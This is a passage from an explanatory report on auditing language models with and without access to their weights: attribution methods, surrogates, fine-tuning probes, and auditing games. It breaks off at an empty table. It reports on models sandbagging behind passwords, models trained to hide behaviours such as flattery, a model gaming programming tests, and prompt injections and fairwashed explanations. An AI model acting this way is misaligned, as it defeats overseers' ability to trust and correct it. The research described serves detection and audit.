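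Many APIs have a temperature setting that controls the randomness of the output. At zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation between replies. But the reply then shows only the most likely answer, so an auditor cannot see a change that moves the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.9.

An audit that relies on log-probabilities may work on one company's model but not another's, because providers differ in whether they return them. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) write in *SMA* that commercial APIs typically return only plain text. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran several methods that use token probabilities on the two OpenAI models, but Gemini's API did not return the values that two of these methods needed.

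Many attribution methods remove part of the prompt and measure how much less likely a fixed answer becomes. They need the probability of that answer under the changed prompt, which log-probabilities for newly generated text do not always provide. Estimating it by sampling is impractical for long answers. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the model produces that exact answer about once in 70,000 attempts.

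An auditor who gets only text can ask for a one-word answer, sort longer answers into categories, or score them in some other way. Sun and colleagues use a score that combines the answer's length relative to the prompt with a measure of similarity in meaning. They alter random sets of words in the prompt, score each answer, and fit a linear regression that gives every word a weight. The weights explain the score that the auditor chose, so a word that makes the answer longer can get a large weight even if the advice stays the same.

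### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method for APIs that return only text. Their Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) compares two sets of sampled answers, so it needs no probabilities from the model. It treats each word, number and punctuation mark as a token and works as follows:

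1. Choose a token and find k near neighbours for it. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which worked better than older software for finding similar words.
2. Sample answers to the original prompt, and to a copy in which a neighbour replaces the token. Their code draws 40 answers to each, and they let each answer run to 256 tokens.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding with a separate model, so that two differently worded answers with the same meaning end up close together.
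4. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Test whether a distance this large could be due to chance.
6. Average the results over the neighbours, and over all the places where the token occurs.

The energy distance is

E = 2A − B − C,

where A is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average among the altered ones. If A is 0.13 and both B and C are 0.10, E is 0.06. (The published algorithm uses similarities where this formula needs distances, which would reverse the sign, but the code uses distances.)

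To test significance without further queries, the software pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40, and recalculates E. It repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce an E at least as large as the original value.

Rauba and colleagues measure distance as one minus cosine similarity. With embeddings scaled to length 1, E then simplifies to the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, so an auditor using this method would miss any change in the answers that leaves their average embedding the same. Rauba and colleagues chose energy distance partly to capture more than the average, but that would require a different distance measure, such as straight-line distance. When they tried straight-line distance, it ranked the words similarly.

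The expected score is also above zero when a swap has no effect, because the averages of two random samples differ by chance. With 40 answers in each set, this expected score is about 5 per cent of the typical distance between two answers. At a significance level of 0.05, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would produce about 50 false positives if none of the tokens mattered. Averaging p-values over neighbours does not give a valid p-value, although doubling the average gives a valid, cautious one.

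Rauba and colleagues illustrate their method and test their design choices. They do not compare their scores with true gradients, although several of the models they used have public weights. In one illustration, a model's legal advice changed with the name of the person asking, which an auditor would want to investigate. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. They take this as a sign that the model is stable, but there may also have been too few answers to detect the effects.

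Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models on the medical prompt. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. They attribute these low correlations to real differences between the models. Sampling noise may also contribute, which an auditor could check by running the analysis twice on the same model.

Even with unlimited answers, the scores would not be gradients. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the change in the token, in the limit of tiny changes. But the algorithm replaces whole words and never divides by the size of the change. A word with no close synonym will therefore tend to score higher than one with many, because its replacement is further from the original.

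### The price of one prompt

If the auditor samples the original prompt once and reuses those answers, the number of answers needed is

tokens × neighbours × samples + samples.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with five neighbours per token, sampling 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 for each neighbour requires 200,040 answers. The published algorithm requires 400,000 because it samples new answers to the original prompt for every neighbour.

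Prices vary a lot between models, so this estimate assumes $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The 200,040 queries use 200 million input tokens, which cost $200, and up to 51 million output tokens, which cost $256. Analysing one prompt therefore costs up to $456, or $4,560 on a model with ten times these prices. Using only one neighbour per token reduces the cost from $456 to about $91. If the API can generate 40 answers per request and charges for the prompt only once, the input cost with five neighbours falls from $200 to $5, but the output cost stays the same.

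An auditor with the weights needs far less computation. Integrated gradients with the 5 to 20 points that Nguyen and colleagues used takes about as much computation as 15 to 60 queries, and it covers every token in the prompt.

DBSA is much cheaper when the auditor has a specific suspicion. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, applies the same kind of comparison to any single change in a prompt. To test whether the lender's model treats Ana differently under another name, the auditor needs two sets of 40 answers, or 80 queries. At the prices above, this costs less than 20 cents for a 1,000-token application.

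### Changing many parts at once

DBSA needs many queries partly because each answer provides information about only one token. An auditor can learn more from each answer by changing many parts of the prompt at random and using regression to separate their effects, as LIME and GEFA do.

For a yes-or-no decision, an auditor can estimate each word's effect more precisely with the same number of queries by changing many words at once. Testing 1,000 words one at a time, with 40 answers for each altered prompt, takes about 40,000 queries and estimates each word's effect on the probability of approval with a standard error of up to 0.11. If the auditor instead swaps a random half of the words in each of 40,000 prompts, gets one answer to each, and fits a linear regression, the standard error is about 1/√40,000, or 0.005, for every word. However, the regression measures a slightly different effect,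 the word's average effect in prompts where about half the other words have also changed, and those prompts may read very oddly.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to find which parts of a supplied document led a model to make a particular statement. The method splits the document into sentences, deletes a random half of them, and records the probability of the original statement. It repeats this with different deletions, converts the probabilities to raw scores, as in the loan model, and fits a linear model to them. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Each remaining weight is a sentence's attribution.

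ContextCite can need fewer queries than the document has sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for a model's answer about the weather in Antarctica. The method works when only a few sentences affect the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this condition by deleting sentences one at a time from news articles and encyclopedia pages, and found that only a few deletions changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

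The ContextCite paper evaluates its attributions in two ways. One test deletes the highest-ranked sentences and measures how far the statement's log-probability falls. The other measures how well the attributions predict the effects of random deletions. The paper tests the method on three datasets with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, semantic similarity, deleting one sentence at a time, and the size of the exact gradient. Its results could improve with up to 256 queries. It also beat KernelSHAP, especially when queries were few.

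This doesn't mean that 32 queries recover the gradient. The gradient's size measures how strongly the statement's probability responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, but not whether a change raises or lowers it. Both tests measure the effects of deleting whole sentences, which is what ContextCite fits. Deletion is probably more useful to an auditor who wants to know which sentences a model relied on, but neither test reveals much about how the model would respond to a slightly different sentence.

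The method predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately for individual words than for sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives on a reading-comprehension dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. They expect word-level attributions to need more queries.

ContextCite works particularly well when one sentence has a large effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to look for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest attribution more than 95 per cent of the time. Two of the test sets were small (20 and 22 cases), and the method sometimes missed injections that changed the answer only slightly.

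All of these experiments used models with public weights, which can supply the probability of any fixed statement. With a text-only API, the auditor could ask for a one-word decision and collect one answer for each random deletion of sentences. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of each sentence's effect is about three percentage points. This is precise enough to find a sentence that decides an application, but not to measure an effect of one percentage point.

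### Interactions between words

A linear model gives each part of the prompt a fixed effect, so it fails when words change each other's meaning. Suppose a language model rates how positive a review is. It gives 0.5 with both words of "not bad" masked, 0.4 with only "not" visible, 0.1 with only "bad" visible, and 0.7 with both visible. Adding up the separate effects predicts 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 instead of 0.7.

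*SPEX* (2025) describes a method that finds such interactions with a Fourier transform for features that are either present or absent. For a set of words T, the Fourier coefficient is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S),

where n is the number of words, f(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible, and the sum covers every possible S. For "not bad", the coefficient of the pair is (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.175. It would be zero if the separate effects simply added up. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and searches for them without trying every combination. This makes it feasible for around 1,000 features, but even 100 features take about 20,000 queries.

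With *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a group of words has a strong interaction, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one word usually have strong coefficients too. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that builds a prediction from many small decision trees, learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX queries the language model with random sets of words masked, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees without further queries. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set in the two tasks where they checked.

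Butler and colleagues used αn log₂ n queries for n features, with α between 2 and 8, which comes to 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features and 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000. They measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts when random parts of the input are masked. Averaged over datasets, ProxySPEX scored about 15 to 25 per cent higher than LASSO, and the gap widened with more queries. The original SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of queries.

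The tests used models that researchers can run themselves, with up to about 8 billion parameters. For the two tasks in which a model generated text, Butler and colleagues measured the perplexity of the original answer, which is another way to express a fixed text's probability. An auditor with a text-only API would have to estimate such values from sampled answers and would probably need many more queries to detect weak interactions.

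### Surrogates that learn from past answers

An auditor can train a smaller model to imitate some aspect of the audited model's behaviour, which avoids querying the audited model again for every prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do this for APIs that return only text. They collect prompts and answers from the audited model and train a surrogate to distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that the surrogate scores as most compatible with a given sentence of the answer.

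Training the surrogate takes 20,000 queries, and explaining prompts afterward takes none. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that deletes sentences and uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so the surrogate uses fewer queries in total once the auditor has explained more than 20 prompts.

Their main test gives the audited model only the chosen sentences and checks whether its new answer still implies the original statement. It then removes those sentences from the full prompt and checks again. The difference between the two scores should be large if the explanation found the right sentences. These are the results for short biographies that each model wrote from a list of facts:

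| Explanation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |

The surrogate comes fairly close to LIME here. It does much worse when the test measures how similar the new answer is to the original statement. On that test, the difference for Llama is 0.023 with the surrogate and 0.301 with LIME. A program that looks for matching text in the prompt and the answer scored 0.240. The surrogate's usefulness depends heavily on which test an auditor trusts.

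The surrogate also has a weakness that neither test addresses. It learns which prompts and answers usually go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal. If the lender's model ignored Ana's income and refused her because of her name, the surrogate might still attribute the refusal to the income sentence, because income normally goes with lending decisions. An auditor should check an attribution by changing the sentence and querying the real model.

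Auditors can also use a smaller public language model as a stand-in for the audited one. *AttriBoT* (2024) does this to speed up an attribution method that deletes one part of the prompt at a time, and reports that smaller stand-ins produce attributions less faithful to the larger model.

The methods in this table measure different things and have different prices. The costs are based on 1,000 input tokens per query at $1 per million input tokens, and exclude the cost of the answers.

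| Method | Parts of the prompt | Queries | Input cost | Reply needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSA, five neighbours | 1,000 words | 200,040 | $200 | Text |
| ProxySPEX | 1,000 words | 20,000–80,000 | $20–80 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| ContextCite | Sentences | 32–256 | $0.03–0.26 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| LIME, text only | Sentences | 1,000 | $1 | Text |
| Rezaee and colleagues' surrogate | Sentences | 20,000 once | $20 once | Text |

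### Agreement with gradient-based attributions

Rezaee and colleagues also compared their surrogate with two attributions that use exact gradients. Input × Gradient multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient. GradientSHAP averages gradients between the input and a baseline, much as integrated gradients does. They added up the token scores within each sentence and checked how often one method's top sentence was among the top two of another:

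| Method whose top sentence they checked | Against GradientSHAP | Against Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, text only | 0.461 | 0.281 |
| Deleting one sentence at a time, with log-probabilities | 0.409 | 0.259 |
| LIME, with log-probabilities | 0.371 | 0.205 |
| GradientSHAP | – | 0.281 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.258 | – |

Prompts in the benchmarks averaged about 15 sentences, so a randomly chosen sentence would be among the top two roughly 13 per cent of the time. The query-only surrogate clearly does better than chance, but it disagrees with GradientSHAP in more than half of cases.

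The two gradient methods disagree with each other even more often, although both use exact gradients of the same model. Missing access therefore can't be the only reason for the surrogate's low agreement, and the choice of attribution method seems to matter at least as much. The text-matching program gets a perfect 1.000 against both gradient methods, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely those two agree. This may come from how the measure handles ties, and it is a reason not to rely too much on the exact figures.

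The comparison covers only rankings of sentences, so it does not show how closely query-only scores for individual tokens follow the gradient. A researcher could test this on any model with public weights by swapping a token, measuring the change in an answer's log-probability, and comparing it with the change that the gradient predicts, ∇f · (e_new − e_old). If the two matched closely, swaps behind an API would give roughly the same information as the gradient. A mismatch would not necessarily mean that the swaps are unreliable, because they measure the model's response to real text, while the gradient only extrapolates from an infinitesimal change.

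## Gradients that queries do not reach

An auditor estimates an input gradient by changing the input. Estimating a parameter gradient the same way would require changing a weight, and estimating an activation gradient would require changing an internal value, but an ordinary API allows neither. The lender can raise the loan model's income weight slightly, run the model again and see how Ana's probability of approval changes. An outside auditor can send any application but cannot change the income weight from 0.05.

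Changing the application changes many internal values at once, by unknown amounts. If the auditor knew the lender's formula, they could work out its three constants from three suitable replies and then calculate any gradient. This generally does not work for deep networks, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs but have different parameter gradients.

### What audits use these gradients for

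When a model gives a biased or dangerous answer, an auditor may want to know which training examples caused it. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) rules this out as infeasible, because every example would need its own retraining. Most practical methods compare parameter gradients instead. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes one of the simplest, TracIn, which scores the influence of training example z on test example z′ as

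Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(z; θₖ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θₖ).

Here ℓ is the loss, θₖ is the weights saved at checkpoint k during training, and ηₖ is the learning rate at that point. Training on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), so the dot product predicts how much that step reduces the loss on z′.

Suppose the lender trained its model on the decisions of human loan officers. They approved both Carla, who earned $50,000 and owed $20,000, and Dan, who earned $20,000 and owed $50,000. The model gives Carla a probability p of 0.378 and Dan 0.007. For an approved applicant with income x₁ and debt x₂, one training step raises Ana's probability by about

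0.25 η (1 − p)(40x₁ + 10x₂ + 1).

With a learning rate of 0.00001, the rise is 0.0034 for Carla's record and 0.0032 for Dan's, so Carla's has slightly more influence. The calculation needs both the weights and the training records.

Having both does not guarantee a reliable answer. Several studies cited in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that influence functions, an older method that also corrects for the curvature of the loss, are fragile and inaccurate on large networks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

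Tracing harmful behaviour to its cause matters most when several parties could be at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can test whether someone poisoned the model's fine-tuning data, but an outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and has to infer the cause.

Auditors also use parameter gradients to fine-tune a model and bring out hidden abilities, and activation gradients to find the internal values behind a behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views, this would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of test conversations. If a classifier could tell, the auditor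 would still not know whether the model uses the information, but the activation gradient would show how strongly the answer responds to it.

Researchers often measure this response with a larger change. In activation patching, which requires access to the model's internals, they replace an internal value with one recorded on another input and see how the answer changes. This is in effect a finite difference inside the model. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, patched a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, as it answered questions about the force of legal rules, such as whether a rule creates an obligation. Patching restored 20 per cent of the model's lost preference for the correct answer at layer 7 and 14 per cent at layer 8, both above the threshold of 9 per cent. When the prompt was worded differently, no layer passed the threshold.

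### Surrogates trained on the model's answers

An auditor without the weights can train a surrogate on the model's outputs and compute the surrogate's gradients. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024) does this for single decisions. It queries the model on inputs near the one in question, trains a small network on the outputs, and uses that network's gradients to identify which parts of the input matter. This is a reasonable method for estimating input gradients. It is much like LIME with a network in place of the linear fit, and, as with LIME, its accuracy depends on the queries.

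An auditor cannot infer a model's parameter gradients from those of a surrogate, even a perfect one. Suppose the surrogate is the loan formula used so far, and the lender's real software computes the same score for every possible application in a different way. The software multiplies income by 0.5 in one layer and by 0.1 in the next. It also reads the applicant's first name and computes an internal value s, which is +1 for a typical man's name and −1 for a typical woman's, and then multiplies s by a weight of zero.

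| At Ana's application | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input gradient (income, debt) | (0.0125, −0.025) | (0.0125, −0.025) |
| Rise after one training step on Carla's record | 0.0011 | 0.0034 |
| Rise after one training step on Dan's record | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |
| Rate for the weight on s | −0.25 | No such weight |

Carla's record has more influence than Dan's on Ana's result in the surrogate, but less in the lender's model. The lender's software splits the income weight into two factors, and a training step moves their product 0.26 times as far as it moves the surrogate's single weight. Debt has one weight in both models, so it counts for relatively more in the lender's. No choice of learning rate would remove this difference.

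The last row concerns hidden abilities. The weight on s is zero, so the name affects no decision, and the surrogate reproduces this correctly. But the lender's model already contains an estimate of the applicant's sex, and a little more training on biased decisions would make the model start using it. An auditor studying the surrogate would see no sign of this.

Surrogates are rarely perfect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that most have to agree with the original only on a finite set of cases. It also describes an exception, Vidal and Schiffer's 2020 method for turning any random forest into a single decision tree that gives the same answer for every input. The method requires access to the forest itself, and the resulting tree does not preserve how the forest divided the work among its trees.

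If the surrogate matches the original only on realistic inputs, even its input gradients can be wrong. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose raw score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The gradient openly shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third field for taxes paid, which are always 40 per cent of income, and changes the score to

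0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes).

For every real applicant the new term is zero, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible by comparison.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose realistic inputs vary in only d independent ways although each has D features. For any classifier and almost any target explanation, another classifier gives the same output on all realistic inputs but has a gradient that, after rescaling, matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. With 100 independent ways and 10,000 features, that is 0.01. An auditor who trains a surrogate only on realistic applications cannot tell which of these classifiers the bank is running, and the surrogate's gradient in the unexplored directions is an arbitrary result of its training. The auditor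 can avoid this by also sending applications whose taxes don't match their income, if the API accepts them. If it doesn't, the auditor can keep only the part of the gradient that lies along realistic changes, as Anders and colleagues propose.

A surrogate can still help the auditor decide what to investigate. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) searches for training documents that make a model less safe, using each document's gradient in a separate reference model. It compresses each gradient to 64 numbers per layer so that it can compare a very large number of documents. As with Carla and Dan, the reference model's ranking need not match the audited model's. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) recommends treating a surrogate's explanation as a hypothesis about the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise assign low confidence to findings from surrogates, and list measuring their uncertainty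 as an unsolved problem.

### Fine-tuning APIs

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example. The customer uploads training examples, the developer's computers calculate the parameter gradients and update the weights, and the customer can then query the changed model.

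The auditor never sees a parameter gradient but can observe its effects through fine-tuning. If the service took one fine-tuning step on Carla's record, Ana's probability would become 0.5011 with the lender's model and 0.5034 with the surrogate. Fine-tuning can therefore distinguish two models that no number of ordinary queries could tell apart. Dividing the change in Ana's probability by the learning rate gives the dot product between the two applicants' parameter gradients, and TracIn needs only such dot products.

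Testing every training record in this way would take one fine-tuning job per record. But the dot product is symmetric, so the auditor can train the model once on the answer being investigated and see which records' losses change the most. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a similar idea with full access to the weights. It trains one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two. An auditor could imitate the training towards the answer with one fine-tuning job and one query per record, if the API returns log-probabilities for supplied text and the developer shares the records.

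In practice the result would be less exact, because a service may take many steps, choose the learning rate itself, or train a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. It also starts from the finished model, while TracIn adds up influence at checkpoints throughout training. The auditor still can't get activation gradients, since they can't select or change an internal value.

These limitations matter less when testing for hidden abilities, which requires only that the fine-tuning works. The best evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides its true ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double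 negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

In the first phase, this team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. It then classified two models correctly, still fewer than guessing would average.

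Fine-tuning helped auditors bring out hidden ability much more than it helped them prove that a model had hidden it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training on a different task did not work reliably. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for reasons of their own.

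### Auditing games with activation tools

Other researchers have tested whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor uncover a hidden motive or secret. In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different access searched a model for a hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, so later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents that can repeat the game many times.

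In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. They then gave a smaller language model the output of various tools and asked it to guess the secret. Tools that read activations consistently improved its guesses, but the best query-only methods did better for all three kinds of secret.

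*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit it. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools, all query-only, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write many varied prompts. Some of these tools need more control over the prompt format than a typical chat API gives.

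How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the models had acquired their behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents describing it, and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. In one case, the agent using ordinary conversation found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that reads activations raised this to 14, and two query-only tools raised it to 15.

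Useful evidence also did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. The agent used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, and found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. It still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

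The white-box tools in *AuditBench* read activations or added something to them. None used gradients, so the comparison shows little about what an auditor would gain from exact gradients.

A more recent activation tool, the natural language autoencoder, did better on the model from the 2025 game. It translates an activation into a paragraph of text, from which a second model tries to reconstruct the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the game's model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that leads it, for example, to put chocolate in every recipe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that agents with this tool discovered the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents without it, even with no access to the training data. Dubach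 (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the alternatives.

The same tool helped Anthropic trace a model's fault to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the translated activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They found the cause without parameter gradients, but they needed the training data to confirm it because the translations can contain false details.

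Hidden motives that researchers have planted may be easier to find than the causes of ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three activation tools, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with two other predicting models, and after another model spent a night trying to optimise the tools' use.

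They suggest that planted behaviours stand out because the activations contain something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

An auditor with query access can find this connection by making the edit and sampling new answers. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs $1 to $2. Internal tools are more useful when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model internally classifies a prompt as a likely test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough to identify causes, and that doing so may require access to the weights or to the circuits that connect internal values. If so, activation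 gradients might succeed where these tools failed, but the study did not test them.

### Internal evidence in audit reports

Yoo examined how an auditor writes reports from internal evidence. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Each report used one of ten packages of evidence. The surface package contained sentences from the passage. The white-box package described how Gemma 2 2B represented the passage internally, using features, intermediate word predictions and other tool outputs. A control package contained the same kinds of internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5, with lower scores better for misuse.

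| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box, wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

White-box evidence led to reports that cited more evidence but supported their claims less well. These reports cited about ten pieces each, and reports given evidence from the wrong passage cited almost as many, while reports based on the surface package cited four. In 39 of the 60 wrong-passage reports, the conclusions were largely correct but the internal evidence was irrelevant, and only three contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

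Yoo concludes only that auditors should validate internal evidence before relying on it. The task gave that evidence little chance to help, because the answer was always in the passage and the internal evidence came from a small model reading it. The misuse scores also favour the surface package, because reports based on it have no internal evidence to misuse. Combining both packages produced the most useful reports, but it also gave the writer seven times as much material as the surface package alone, so the improvement may not come from the internal evidence.

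The control would be worth repeating with gradients. An auditor who receives attributions from a developer could give the report's writer attributions from another case instead and see whether the conclusions change. If the conclusions stay the same, they don't depend on the attributions.

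## What more queries can buy, and what they cannot

A company that refuses to give an auditor access to its model's internals may still allow more queries. Whether the auditor should accept that substitute depends on what the audit has to find out. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published measurements of how many extra queries it takes to make up for the missing access in three audit tasks.

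### Measuring the exchange rate

They vary the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranges from the model's output alone to all of its hidden layers. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe, a small neural network they train to carry out the audit from the auditor's information.

For each combination of the three, they train the probe with 64 different random seeds and measure how well it does on new cases. They then draw curves connecting the combinations where the probe does equally well. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many queries, an auditor can make up for less access by making more queries.

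Training the probes requires full access and the right answers, so this method can be used in the laboratory but not in a real audit. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve.

### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. If a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, its gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and used the probe to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries.

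Access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap depends only on the outputs, so the auditor's main problem is sampling error. With approval rates near one half, counting approvals among 50 men and 50 women estimates the gap with a standard error of 0.10. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is 0.01, and the auditor needs neither a probe nor internal access.

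### Swapped responses

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender that would refuse Ana might return the response for a similar applicant whom it would approve. The probe takes Ana's application and the reply as input and classifies whether the reply is the model's response to her application.

Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers. To make the swaps hard to spot, they chose each substitute to be the nearest input with the opposite decision and similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

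With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries were made or however large the probe was, because an "approved" decision looks the same whichever application produced it. On average across the data and compute settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details of the substitute that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

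This result depends on choosing the substitutes carefully. When the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite decision, the substitutes lay close to the decision boundary and had raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. An auditor whose API returns numerical scores could therefore detect cheating that relied on such substitutes.

The queries in this experiment are also training examples for the probe. The probe then classifies each reply separately, on models not used in its training. A real auditor could compare many replies from the same model. If the lender approved Ana but refused an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income, the auditor would have reason to investigate. The result shows that a single yes-or-no reply contains no evidence of a swap, but it does not rule out finding evidence in a large set of replies.

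### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models with public weights and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. These are the AUROC scores for the largest probe:

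| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and log-probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
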